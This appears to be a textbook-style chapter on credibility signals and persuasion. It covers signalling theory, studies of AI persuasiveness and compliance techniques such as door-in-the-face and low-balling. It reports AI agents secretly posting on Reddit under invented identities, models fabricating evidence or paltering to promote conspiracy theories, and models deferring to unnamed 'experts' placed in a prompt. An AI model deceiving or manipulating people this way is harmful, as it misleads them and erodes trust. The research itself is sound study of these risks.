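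High credibility can also be a disadvantage when the audience already agrees. In 1978, Brian Sternthal, Ruby Dholakia and Clark Leavitt found that people who favoured a consumer protection bill supported it more after hearing from a moderately credible source than from a highly credible one. They proposed that supporters let a trusted source make the case, but think of their own arguments when the source seems less credible, and that this strengthens their support.

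A source with little credibility can gain some by arguing against its own interest. Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams showed this in 1966 with statements they attributed to either a prosecutor or a convicted criminal. The criminal persuaded hardly anyone when he argued that the courts should have less power. When he argued that they should have more, he was about as persuasive as the prosecutor. His expertise was the same in both cases, but he had no selfish reason to want more powerful courts.

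Confidence makes speakers more credible, but it can backfire when they turn out to be wrong. In a 2007 study by Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues, people judging witnesses in a mock trial at first found a confident witness more credible than a hesitant one. When both turned out to have made a mistake, the witness who had been confident about it lost more credibility, and people then found the one who had admitted to being unsure more believable. In later work, Tenney and others found that people punish overconfident statements more than an overconfident manner, perhaps because a speaker can deny having claimed anything by speaking firmly.

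### Which signals deserve belief

In most of these experiments, researchers attached different names to the same text. The results therefore show which signs people respond to, but not whether responding to them is wise. Signalling theory addresses that second question for situations in which one side knows something the other can't observe and may have a reason to lie about it. The economist Michael Spence developed the theory in the 1970s to explain why employers value degrees.

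Suppose a clean audit would bring any charity an extra £20,000 in donations. A well-run charity can get one for £5,000. A badly run charity would have to falsify its accounts and risk prosecution, which it counts as a cost of £40,000. Only the well-run charity will think an audit worthwhile, so donors can treat a clean audit as a sign that a charity is well run. If any charity can write "independently audited" on its website at no risk, both kinds will do so and donors will learn nothing from the claim.

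When a source might gain by lying, a signal of its credibility is trustworthy only if it is harder to fake than to earn. Expense alone is not enough, because a glossy brochure costs honest and dishonest charities the same. A stranger who tells you the time could easily lie, but you can usually believe him because he has nothing to gain by it.

Arguing against one's own interest is a sign of credibility when the concession would hurt a self-serving source. Macmillan's textbook quotes a politician who says that Democrats have no monopoly on good ideas, but saying this is much easier than voting for a Republican bill. Sounding confident does a source no immediate harm, but it can hurt a source who was wrong if the audience later finds out. When nobody will check, a bluffer can sound confident as easily as an expert.

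The value of a signal can be calculated with Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a claim after new evidence. Suppose Maya is choosing among 200 charities, of which 100 are reliable and 100 are not. An auditor's report appears on the websites of 90% of the reliable charities and 30% of the unreliable ones. That makes 90 reliable and 30 unreliable charities with a report, so the chance that a charity with a report is reliable is 90 out of 120, or 75%. In symbols:

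P(reliable | report) = (0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75

Now suppose that forging a report becomes easy, and 90% of unreliable charities display one too. Of the 180 charities with a report, 90 are reliable, so a charity with a report has a 50% chance of being reliable. That is the same chance Maya started with, even though the reliable charities have changed nothing and their reports are still genuine.

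How much a report raises the chance that a charity is reliable depends on the ratio between the two rates and on the starting odds. If only 9% of reliable charities and 3% of unreliable ones had a report, seeing one would still raise the chance from 50% to 75%. If the rates were the original 90% and 30% but only one charity in ten were reliable, a report would raise the chance from 10% to 25%.

Maya can also learn from a missing report. With the original rates and even starting odds, 10 reliable and 70 unreliable charities have no report, so a charity without one has only a 12.5% chance of being reliable. Once forgery is common, 10 of each kind lack a report, so she can't learn anything from a missing report either.

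Several signals can be stronger evidence than one, but only if each is separately hard to fake. An independent second signal with the same rates would raise the chance from 75% to 90%. But if every charity that displays the first signal, honestly or not, would also display the second, the chance stays at 75%.

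## Credibility signals and factual claims from language models

Forging an auditor's report takes a dishonest charity some effort, but a language model can easily produce a citation, a job title or a confident tone, whether or not it has any basis. Such signals should therefore be weak evidence that a model is right, but in experiments people often respond to them anyway. However, the best predictor of how far a model changes someone's attitude has been the number of factual claims it makes.

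### Citations

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 US adults answers from Google's AI Overviews to questions on nine topics, such as gun control and inflation. Adding reference links increased people's trust in the answers and their willingness to share them. Valid links and broken or hallucinated links raised trust equally. When Li and Aral split the results by topic, links reliably raised trust on only three of the nine. The study measured trust in the answers, not whether people changed their minds about the topics.

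In Ding, Facciani and colleagues' *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025), 303 people asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each answer had zero, one or five citations. Citations raised trust, and one citation raised it as much as five did. For some participants, the links came from searches about other people's questions. Answers with these random citations received lower trust ratings than answers with valid ones.

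Participants could hover over a link to see its address, but did so for only 193 of 1,976 answers with citations. Those who checked a random citation trusted the answer no more than people trusted answers without citations (7.55 against 7.73). Some may have checked because they already doubted the answer, so what they found may not fully explain the low rating.

The two studies disagree about whether bad references increase trust less than good ones do. A web address about an unrelated subject may be easier to spot than a hallucinated reference that seems to fit. A false citation helps a model most when nobody checks it, and participants in Ding and colleagues' study left about nine in ten citations unchecked.

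Information about sources can also help people choose better answers. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) asked 21 crowd workers to compare pairs of answers, one of which drew on better material. Workers picked the better answer as more trustworthy in 84 of 300 comparisons. This rose to 165 when the researchers added truthful explanations of each answer's sources or omissions. In some of these comparisons, only the better answer had sources, and the explanations included a warning that the weaker answer had no traceable origin. Workers tended to dismiss sources when the question was a matter of taste, such as which Marvel film is best. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) recommends providing accurate, relevant sources and pointing out inconsistencies in a model's answer.

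### Claimed identities

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to dispute them. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed the 1,532 comments the accounts posted. In 43% of them, the agent claimed a social, professional or personal identity, such as trauma counsellor or immigrant.

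The agents appealed to formal credentials in only 4% of their comments, to personal experience in 65%, and to outside sources such as laws or research in 75%. Most comments by people on the same forum make no claim to authority. Because the agents are software and have no personal lives, they must have invented any personal experience they described.

These figures measure what the agents wrote, not whether an invented career changed anyone's mind. They also partly reflect how the Zurich researchers chose the comments. For each post, the researchers generated sixteen replies and published the one that another model ranked highest. Jaidka and Ahmed also used a model for their coding, and for the authority labels they relied on an earlier paper's validation of the scheme.

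Giving a chatbot an official identity can make people more careful. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) tested chatbots with community health workers in India, who had to judge advice that was sometimes wrong. The workers accepted more than half of the incorrect answers from a chatbot with no special identity, and they relied too heavily on one with a narrative identity. When the chatbot was presented as the health department, they slowed down and became better at telling correct advice from incorrect. This suggests that authority does not work only as a mental shortcut, since a shortcut should have made them quicker to accept both.

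### Confidence and explanations

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had people take a ten-question quiz while a partner tried to persuade them to choose the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. The partner was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned a bonus for succeeding. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, so they had a reason to resist bad advice.

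Quiz takers chose the wrong answer 46% of the time when Claude argued for it and 35% of the time when a human did. For right answers, the figures were 89% and 85%. Many quiz takers would have answered those questions correctly unaided, which limited how much Claude could outperform a human.

Liu and colleagues' analysis of the wording suggests that Claude did better because it expressed more conviction. Claude became less persuasive over the quiz, while the humans did not. This resembles the mock-trial finding about confident witnesses who make mistakes, although quiz takers had to notice for themselves that some of the advice was bad.

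Li and Aral also tested answers with coloured highlighting that marked how certain the model was of each passage. However, people trusted highlighted answers less, even when the colours marked high-confidence passages as well as low-confidence ones. People could therefore place more trust in a model that hides its uncertainty than in one that shows it.

A detailed explanation doesn't necessarily protect people from false claims, because they may lack the knowledge to check its reasoning. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) cites an experiment by Danry and colleagues in which deceptive explanations persuaded people more than accurate explanations or no explanation did.

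### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people who were much better at persuasion than the average online worker. Participants rated their agreement with one of ten UK policy positions from 0 to 100 before and after a typed conversation with a partner. The researchers did not tell them whether the partner was a person or a model. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic.

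The models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, had instructions to persuade by providing information. On average they moved attitudes by about 13 points more than the control conversation did. The table gives the results, in percentage points, for each class of human persuader.

| Human persuaders | Who they were | Shift compared with control | AI's lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random laypeople | 132 online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
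| Selected laypeople | 87 of the best performers in a tournament of 1,154 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 people from a UK fundraising firm | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 people who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Coached debaters | 43 of the same debaters | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's lead over coached debaters is based only on AI conversations from the same study, so it does not equal 13 minus 9.7. By the same measure, its lead over debaters before coaching was 6.0 points.

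The debaters chose the ten issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and competed for a top prize of £1,000 as well as a bonus for each conversation. Even so, no human persuader in the first two studies had an estimated effect as large as the models' average. The best, a coached debater, reached 9.9 points. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the type of persuader.

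The debaters had two four-hour coaching sessions with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against the AI, see how persuasive each of their conversations had been, and read what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made about 50% more factual claims, but they became only 1.0 point more persuasive, which could be due to chance.

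Slowing and shortening the AI's messages closed the gap in persuasiveness between the models and the coached debaters. The elite debaters had averaged 54 words and 95 seconds per message, while the models averaged 294 words and replied in under a second. Hackenburg and colleagues held some models to about 55 words and 92 seconds. These constrained models were 4.2 points less persuasive than unconstrained ones, and their estimated difference from the coached debaters was 0.0 points (confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

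The constraint changed length and speed together, so we can't tell which of them mattered. The models' lead may also depend on people having to type their replies. At an ordinary speaking pace of 150 words a minute, a debater could say nearly 240 words in 95 seconds. The platform also prevented people from pasting text or typing while they waited for a reply, and a campaigner who could paste prepared answers would be less limited.

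The same paper includes a study of real donations, in which a model also beat professional canvassers.

### Counting claims

The longer messages contained more fact-checkable claims. Unconstrained models made about 37 per conversation, and constrained ones about 12. Hackenburg and colleagues compared 13 groups of conversations, some with human persuaders and some with AI. The average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. They measured claims on a logarithmic scale, on which going from 5 to 10 counts as much as going from 20 to 40. After adjusting for the number of claims, they found no reliable difference between AI and human persuaders. Persuasion was also more strongly associated with the number of claims than with the number of words.

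The 89% describes averages for whole groups, so counting claims may not predict how one person responds. The constrained models also don't fit a simple version of this account well, because they made more than twice as many claims as coached debaters and did no better. Coaching added about 1.6 claims per conversation, an increase of 54%, which implies that coached debaters made four or five.

Participants' ratings of their partners still suggest that information helped the models persuade. Constraining the models lowered ratings of argument strength and of how much participants had learned by about 12 points each, while ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell by only 6 or 7.

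In 71% of human conversations, the persuaders reported relying more on stories, the other person's values, or open questions and reflective listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones, and AI outperformed them by 6.0 points. Listening gave no persuasive advantage, as in the canvassing experiment by Santoro and colleagues. But the persuaders chose their own approach, and may have turned to listening when someone seemed hard to persuade. The fact-led conversations may also have contained too few facts to be a strong comparison, since even the debaters made only about three claims per conversation before coaching.

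Confident wording does not explain the models' advantage here, contrary to what Liu and colleagues suggested. The models used fewer emphatic words than the human persuaders, though also fewer hedges, and adjusting for these differences did not reduce the models' advantage.

The researchers had told the models to provide information because of an earlier experiment. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) studied 76,977 UK adults and randomly assigned the model one of eight strategies. A basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible moved attitudes by 8.3 points, while an instruction to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. The next-best strategy gained 1.4 points over the basic instruction. Giving the model personal information about the participant added only about 0.4 points.

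Two strategies from research on people, moral reframing and deep canvassing, did worse than the basic instruction. Moral reframing presents a position in terms of the target's own values. A model imitating deep canvassing in a nine-minute text chat differs in many ways from a volunteer at the door, so the result is weak evidence about human canvassers.

Across the strategies, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The correlation was strong, at 0.76, but its interval was wide, from 0.05 to 0.99, because there were few strategies to compare.

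Asking models for more facts also made their claims less accurate. A version of GPT-4o from March 2025 made more than 25 claims per conversation under the information instruction and fewer than 10 under the others, but only 62% of its claims were accurate under the information instruction, compared with 78% under the others. The false claims may have been a by-product of the extra persuasion rather than a cause. When the researchers told another model to use fabricated information, it became no more persuasive. However, this was a weak test, because the instruction to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

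### Arguments or a cue to competence

In the 2026 studies, the number of accurate claims accounted for 75% of the variation between groups, compared with 89% for all claims. Participants may still have been thinking about the claims rather than just counting them, because a false claim can be a good argument to someone who doesn't know it is false. These participants mostly couldn't tell when claims were false, and the share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with the feeling that the partner had lied or made things up.

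Hackenburg and colleagues offer three explanations for why messages with more claims are more persuasive. Suppose the charity's agent gives Maya a dozen facts about flood relief. Each fact might persuade her a little. A longer list might also be more likely to include the one fact that answers her worry. Or she might infer from the number of facts that the charity has a strong case, without thinking about any of them.

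In the first two explanations, people are persuaded by the facts as arguments, while in the third they take the number of facts as a cue. All three predict that more claims will persuade more people, so the correlation can't show which is right. The ratings can't either, because someone impressed by a long list would probably also say that the arguments were strong.

Other evidence is mixed. Long messages that arrive instantly may leave people less opportunity to think of objections, which would favour persuasion through cues. But the elaboration likelihood model predicts that attitudes based on cues fade faster. When the researchers contacted participants again months later, the language models' effect had not faded proportionally faster than the humans'.

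Petty and Cacioppo's 1984 experiment varied the number and the strength of arguments separately, for students with and without a stake in the exam. Neither Hackenburg study varied the number of claims while holding their quality fixed, let alone separately for people with more and less at stake. The constrained condition reduced the number of claims, but it also changed the length and speed of the messages.

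### Conspiracy theories and the effect of requiring accuracy

If people can't tell a model's true claims from its false ones, the model should be able to persuade them of a false conclusion about as effectively as a true one. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, such as the idea that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. A model then argued either for or against it. The table shows the average change in belief on a 0–100 scale in the first three studies, which all used GPT-4o.

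| Version of GPT-4o | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |

The standard safeguards made little difference. Without the accuracy instruction, the model raised people's belief in a theory about as much as it lowered it, although arguing against a theory more often changed belief by a very large amount. In the first study, 16% of people who heard the case against moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for.

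Telling the model to be accurate made it less than half as effective at promoting conspiracies but about as effective at debunking them. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't, and it often began presenting facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Those conversations lowered belief by 14 points. When it did argue for the theory, it still had 64% of the effect of the standard version.

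It could do this without lying by using true statements to mislead, which Costello and colleagues call paltering. Quoting the 91p while hiding the missing supplies would be an example. Fact-checking each claim would not catch it. Even the most accurate quarter of the conversations promoting conspiracies raised belief by 5 to 12 points, depending on the study.

In the fourth study, Costello and colleagues allowed four models, then among the most advanced, to invent evidence. The results of arguing for a theory differed sharply.

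| Model | Change in belief | Claims that were false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 41% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 89% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 4% |

GPT-5.2 mostly ignored the instruction and argued against the theory. Among the three models that complied, the one with the fewest false claims raised belief in the theory the most. The models differ in too many ways for this to show that accuracy helped, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model persuades mainly by lying.

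After the conversations promoting a theory, a second conversation corrected the model's false claims. In the first study, this lowered belief by 19 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. Participants received the correction immediately, so the study doesn't show how long its effect lasts. The sleeper effect gives some reason to worry that it fades, because the correction came after the message. The effect of a detailed rebuttal may last longer than that of a brief note, because a rebuttal gives people new arguments to remember.

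People were more cautious about what they would say in public. In the fourth study, they wrote mock social media posts before and after the conversation. When the model argued against a theory, the proportion of people who would probably share a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points, but when the model argued for the theory, that proportion rose by less than 9 points with any of the models.

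### When people know the source is an AI

Several earlier studies reviewed by Noels and colleagues found that people were more sceptical of a text when it carried an AI label. In one, people judged arguments labelled as AI-written less persuasive than identical arguments labelled as human. In another, people thought an AI adviser less competent but were just as willing to use its advice.

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a message changed people's support for a policy, rather than how persuasive they judged it to be. The researchers gave 1,601 Americans the same AI-written message. Each person was told that an expert AI model had written it, that a human policy expert had, or nothing about its author. Support rose by nearly 10 points on average, and the AI label made no reliable difference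 compared with the human label or no label. The message was about 1 point less persuasive with the AI label than with the human label, with a confidence interval from 2.9 points less to 0.8 points more.

Older people were an exception, and responded less well to the AI label than to the human one. The label also called the AI an expert, so the study doesn't show what happens when people learn only that software wrote a message. The study used policies on which few people have firm opinions, such as paying college athletes. Gallegos and colleagues did not measure participants' general attitudes to AI. These may matter, because in Costello and colleagues' experiments, people who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more, whichever side the model argued.

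Believing that they are talking to an AI can make people easier to persuade in a conversation. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes experiments in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies and argued against each participant's initial view, but the researchers told some participants that they were talking to a chatbot and others that they were talking to a person. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and were persuaded more.

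Tomaino's explanation is that people see little point in trying to change an AI's mind. In pilot studies, many said that an AI can't really hold an opinion, or that its position is fixed in its code. When people disagree with another person, they usually defend their view and, in doing so, come up with reasons to keep it.

This effect depends on having someone to argue with. Gallegos and colleagues may have found nothing like it because their participants read a message and could not reply. It is also unclear whether people would be as passive about something that matters more to them than when to exercise. If the effect does extend to charity appeals, telling Maya that it is software would not necessarily make an agent less persuasive, and she might be less likely to tell it that charities waste money.

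### Models as targets

A language model can also be the target of persuasion, for example when an agent asks other agents for advice before acting. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) gave four models yes-or-no questions on reading comprehension, reasoning and ethics. Most prompts included an answer attributed to one or more friends, experts or other language models. This answer was right half the time, whatever the source.

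The table shows how often the models gave the wrong answer when nine sources had supposedly agreed on it.

| Type of question | Nine experts | Nine other models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading comprehension | 37% | 16% |
| Reasoning | 39% | 16% |
| Ethics | 64% | 39% |

Some of these errors would have happened anyway. Without any advice, the models got between 4% and 12% of the reading and reasoning questions wrong, and between 13% and 38% of the ethics questions. But these baseline errors can't explain the gap between experts and other models, because the questions were the same. Friends had about as much influence as other models.

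In a second experiment, the models received opposite answers from one human and one other language model. They seldom changed the answer they had given without advice. When they did change it, they sided with a human expert in 81% to 95% of cases, depending on the type of question. If the human was a friend, they sided more often with the other model.

Following nine real experts would usually be sensible, but the prompts gave no names, reasons or evidence of expertise. Another agent could therefore have produced the same effect just by typing the word "experts".

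## When asking for a commitment works

Maya has already said that nobody should spend the winter in a flooded house, so when the charity's agent asks her for £5, refusing may feel like going back on her word. Psychologists who study commitment between people have concentrated on three sequences of requests. Foot-in-the-door starts with a request so small that most people grant it, door-in-the-face starts with one so large that nearly everyone refuses, and low-balling gets a yes before raising the price.

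Each technique at least doubled the number of people who agreed in its best-known experiment. Later averages show smaller effects, and under some conditions the techniques reduce agreement.

### Starting with a small request

Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser published the first experiments on foot-in-the-door in 1966. In one, a man telephoned housewives in Palo Alto, California, on behalf of a consumer group and asked them eight questions about the soaps they used. Three days later he called again with a much larger request, to let five or six men into the house for two hours to go through the cupboards and list every household product. Each row of the table describes 36 women.

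| Before the large request | Agreed to the visit |
| --- | --- |
| Answered the questions about soap | 52.8% |
| Agreed to answer, but the caller never asked the questions | 33.3% |
| Heard about the consumer group, with no request | 27.8% |
| No earlier call | 22.2% |

Agreeing to answer the questions without going on to answer them made little difference. The gap between 33.3% and 22.2% is only four women.

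In the second experiment, Freedman and Fraser tested how closely the two requests had to match. They asked people either to display a small sign or to sign a petition, about either safe driving or keeping California beautiful. About two weeks later, a different person asked to put up a large, ugly "Drive Carefully" billboard on their front lawn. Only 16.7% of people agreed if nobody had approached them before.

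| Subject of the first request | Small sign | Petition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safe driving | 76.0% | 47.8% |
| Keeping California beautiful | 47.6% | 47.4% |

The first request worked best when it matched the second in both subject and task. But even a petition about the beauty of California nearly tripled the number of people who agreed to a billboard about driving. A wish to stand by their opinions on road safety can't have influenced these people, because the petition was about something else.

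Freedman and Fraser suggested that people who grant a small request start to see themselves as the sort of person who helps with such things. This became known as the self-perception explanation, after the psychologist Daryl Bem's theory that people partly work out their own attitudes by observing what they do. If Maya signs a petition for flood defences on Monday, she may conclude that she cares about floods, and therefore agree when someone asks her for money on Thursday.

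The first step does not require a conversation. *Fund-Raising on the Web* (2001) describes an experiment in which 1,008 people from email lists received an invitation to visit a humanitarian organisation's website. Only the order of the web pages differed between groups. Visitors who were asked to sign a petition first complied with the donation request more often than those who saw the donation request straight away.

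### Starting with a large request

Robert Cialdini and colleagues tried the reverse order in 1975. They asked students at Arizona State University to work as unpaid counsellors at a juvenile detention centre for two hours a week over at least two years. When the students refused, the same person asked them to take a group of young offenders to the zoo for two hours instead. Half of them agreed, compared with 16.7% of students who heard only the zoo request.

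The zoo trip may simply have sounded easy after the request for two years of counselling. Miller, Seligman and colleagues (1976) use a story about Blondie and Dagwood, a married couple in an American comic strip, to show why the cause is hard to identify. Blondie asks to keep a hat, a dress and shoes. When Dagwood refuses, she asks to keep only the hat, which is all she wanted. He may give in because the hat costs less than all three items, or because Blondie seems to be making a sacrifice.

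To separate these possibilities, Cialdini and colleagues had described both favours to one group of students but asked them only for the zoo trip. If contrast explained the result, this group should also have found the trip easy by comparison, yet only 25% agreed. With 24 students in each group, the experiment can't exclude a modest effect of contrast, but it suggests the refusal mattered more.

Their explanation was reciprocal concession. A requester who gives up a large demand seems to be doing the target a favour, like the man with the Cokes in Regan's experiment, and the target returns it by agreeing to a smaller one. This doesn't require the target to change her view of herself, and such a change could make her less likely to agree, since she has just refused to help.

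In another of their experiments, students were first asked to chaperone children on a museum visit, a request no larger than the one about the zoo that followed. One in three agreed to the zoo trip, the same share as in the group that heard only that request. Among students who had first refused the extreme request, 54.1% agreed. The second request therefore has to look like a concession, because asking twice did not raise agreement on its own.

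*Does social psychology persist over half a century?* (Genschow, Westfal and colleagues, 2021) replicated this result in a preregistered study with the same three conditions. According to Genschow's account for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, the team approached 410 people on the campus of the University of Cologne, compared with the original 72. People again agreed most often after refusing an extreme request, at rates close to those in Arizona 45 years earlier.

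Guilt is another possible explanation besides reciprocal concession. Refusing to help young offenders might make a student feel guilty, and agreeing to the zoo trip gives him a way to feel better. Murray Millar tested this in 2002 by asking people to record their meals for three months and, when they refused, for four days. The sequence increased compliance only when he had told people both that their refusal would harm the study and that the four days would be just as useful as the three months. Compliance did not increase in the other groups even though they received the same concession, which reciprocity alone does not easily explain.

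Timing also matters. Nicolas Guéguen and colleagues had waitresses offer dessert to restaurant customers and then, if they declined, tea or coffee. This sold more hot drinks when the second offer came immediately, but not when it came three minutes later. By then the waitress may no longer seem to be making a concession, or the customer may have stopped feeling bad about refusing dessert.

Agreeing to the second request also doesn't reliably predict what people do later. Medical Xpress (2012) reports that Thomas Feeley and colleagues found door-in-the-face gets people to agree but is far less successful at getting them to hand over money. An experiment in the Austrian Alps was one exception. A seller who offered passers-by two pounds of cheese for eight euros and then one pound for four sold more than when he offered only the single pound. Those customers paid immediately, whereas if someone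 promises to donate next week, their guilt or sense of obligation can fade before they have to pay.

### Raising the price after a yes

In low-balling, the requested action stays the same, but the terms get worse once the target has agreed. A car salesman might agree a price with a customer and then claim that his manager needs another $500. Cialdini and another group of colleagues tested the technique in 1978 by inviting psychology students to take part in an experiment at 7 a.m. They told some students the time at the outset and others only after they had said yes. In the first group, 7 of the 29 students turned up (24.1%), compared with 18 of the 34 in the second (52.9%). Unlike many studies of door-in-the-face, this one measured attendance and not just verbal agreement, so it showed that the technique affected what students did.

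*The low-ball compliance procedure* (Burger and Caputo, 2015) combined 19 studies and found that 53.7% of people complied after a low-ball, compared with 32.6% of those who heard the full terms from the start. The analysis pooled participants from every study, which can distort the result when one study has a very large effect and unequal groups. In the most extreme study, Robert-Vincent Joule (1987) asked smokers to go without tobacco, and 75% complied after a low-ball, compared with 4% without one. Leaving that study out changes the totals only slightly, to 52% and 33%. Unpublished failures could distort the result more, since the analysis covered only published articles.

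Raising the amount requested too far can make the technique fail. In a 1989 study by Wang, Brownstein and Katzev, fundraisers for the American Cancer Society got people to agree to a smaller donation and then raised the request to a total of $2.

| First sum requested | Gave $2 in the end |
| --- | --- |
| $1.50 | 40.5% |
| $1.00 | 18.9% |
| $0.50 | 10.8% |
| None (asked for $2 immediately) | 26.3% |

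Each group had fewer than 40 people, so no single comparison with the bottom row is reliable. But Burger and Caputo found the same pattern elsewhere. In the five studies that raised the cost by at least half, low-balling produced slightly less compliance than asking for the full amount (27.6% against 35.5%), though that difference could be chance. They suggest that a steep rise may provoke reactance because it looks like a trick. People may also judge the new price against the old one, so $2 seems expensive to someone who expected to pay 50 cents.

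The agent would be manipulating Maya if it told her that a dehumidifier costs £5 a day to hire, waited for her to agree, and then mentioned a £1 delivery charge that it had known about all along. Door-in-the-face is also manipulative if the persuader never wanted the large favour, because the concession is then a pretence. Foot-in-the-door can be honest, since a charity may well want both the signature and the donation.

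### Who makes the second request

The explanations for these techniques are easy to confuse because in each one the target has said something and then feels inclined to agree. They differ in why she feels that way. In the self-perception explanation, she has drawn a conclusion about herself. In the consistency explanation, she would be uncomfortable if her next action clashed with her last one. In explanations based on reciprocal concession and obligation to the requester, she feels she owes something to a particular person.

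The two explanations therefore predict different results when someone else makes the second request. If the target agrees because of how she sees herself, a stranger should also be able to get her to agree, whereas an obligation to one person gives her no reason to say yes to another.

| Technique | Same requester | Different requester | Final request only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Foot-in-the-door (Freedman and Fraser, billboard) | Not tested | 76.0% | 16.7% |
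| Door-in-the-face (Cialdini and colleagues, second experiment) | 55.5% | 10.5% | 31.5% |
| Low-balling (Burger and Petty, first experiment) | 55.0% | No reliable increase | 20.0% |

Foot-in-the-door worked well even when a different person made the second request, so it can't depend entirely on feeling obliged to the first requester. Door-in-the-face failed when the requester changed. Reciprocal concession predicts this, because a second person who asks for a smaller favour has not given anything up.

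Low-balling also worked poorly when a different person made the second request. Jerry Burger and Richard Petty concluded in 1981 that the target feels she has made a promise to the requester. Cialdini and colleagues had explained low-balling as a commitment to the action, but a student committed to an action should carry it out no matter who announces the new terms. Burger and Petty also found that when the requester prevented people from carrying out the first request, those people were more likely to grant the second, presumably because they still owed him some help.

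People may also comply because they care how they look to the requester. In two experiments that Burger and Caputo describe, the requester interrupted some people before they could say yes to the first price. These people agreed to the higher price less often than those who had said yes aloud, perhaps because nobody had heard them agree and so nobody could think them insincere. But saying yes aloud could also strengthen a promise to the requester or a commitment to the action. Burger and Caputo think all three explanations probably contribute.

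If people learn about themselves from what they do, someone who turns down a large request should decide that she is not a helper and refuse the next request too. Snyder and Cunningham (1975) tested this in *To comply or not comply* by telephoning people and asking them to answer either 8 questions, which almost everyone would accept, or 50, which almost everyone would refuse. A different organisation then asked them to answer 30. Agreement was highest among people who had granted the small request and lowest among those who had refused the large one.

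This seems to contradict door-in-the-face, in which refusing a large request makes people more willing to agree to a smaller one. The change of requester probably explains the difference. When the same person returns with a smaller request, the target feels pressure to make a concession in return, and this outweighs whatever she concluded about herself from refusing. A new requester hasn't conceded anything, so only that conclusion affects her response.

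Self-perception is harder to separate from the wish to be consistent. Burger and Guadagno (2003), in *Self-Concept Clarity and the Foot-In-The-Door Procedure*, asked some students to sign a letter urging the US president to help the homeless, and phoned a few days later about a food drive. Signing made students more likely to help with the drive if they had a clear and stable idea of who they were. Students with a vague self-image may not draw any lasting conclusion about themselves from signing one letter. But it may also be that people with a clear self-image care more about acting consistently with it.

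### Average effects of foot-in-the-door

The billboard experiment is a poor guide to what a fundraiser should expect. A 1983 meta-analysis of foot-in-the-door by Arthur Beaman and colleagues found a small average effect, and nearly half of the studies showed no effect or one in the wrong direction. A year later, James Dillard, John Hunter and Michael Burgoon estimated the correlation between using the technique and compliance at about 0.17 under favourable conditions, with a good cause and no payment. Their estimate for door-in-the-face was 0.15.

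The practical effect of a correlation of 0.17 depends on how many people would agree anyway. With two groups of equal size, it could mean that agreement rises from about 41% to 59%, or from 5% to 15%. Either increase would be valuable to a charity, but both are far smaller than the increase from 17% to 76% in the table above.

In 1999 Burger reviewed this research again and argued that the results vary because a small request starts several processes at once. Some, such as self-perception, make the target more likely to agree to the next request, while others, such as reactance, make her less likely to. The net effect depends on how the requester carries out the technique, and three details seem particularly important.

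The first request works better if people do what it asks, as the women who answered the questions about soap did. People who only say yes have less behaviour from which to draw a conclusion about themselves. The two requests should also be related, although a loose connection can be enough, as it was with the California petition.

For a first request to work, people must also feel that they chose to help. In *The Effects of Monetary Incentives and Labeling on the Foot-in-the-Door Effect*, Burger and Caldwell (2003) paid some participants $1 to sign a petition about homelessness. They saw themselves as less altruistic than those who signed for nothing, and two days later were less willing to work on a food drive. They could attribute signing to the money instead of to a wish to help. The study is among the better evidence for self-perception because it measured how people saw themselves as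 well as what they agreed to.

Asking for a small commitment first sometimes backfires. In *When Manipulation Backfires*, Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger (1999) varied whether the larger request came immediately or two days later, and whether the same person made it. Three of the four combinations increased compliance. When the same person asked again immediately, people were less likely to agree than if they had heard only the large request. They may have felt that they had just done this person a favour and it was somebody else's turn.

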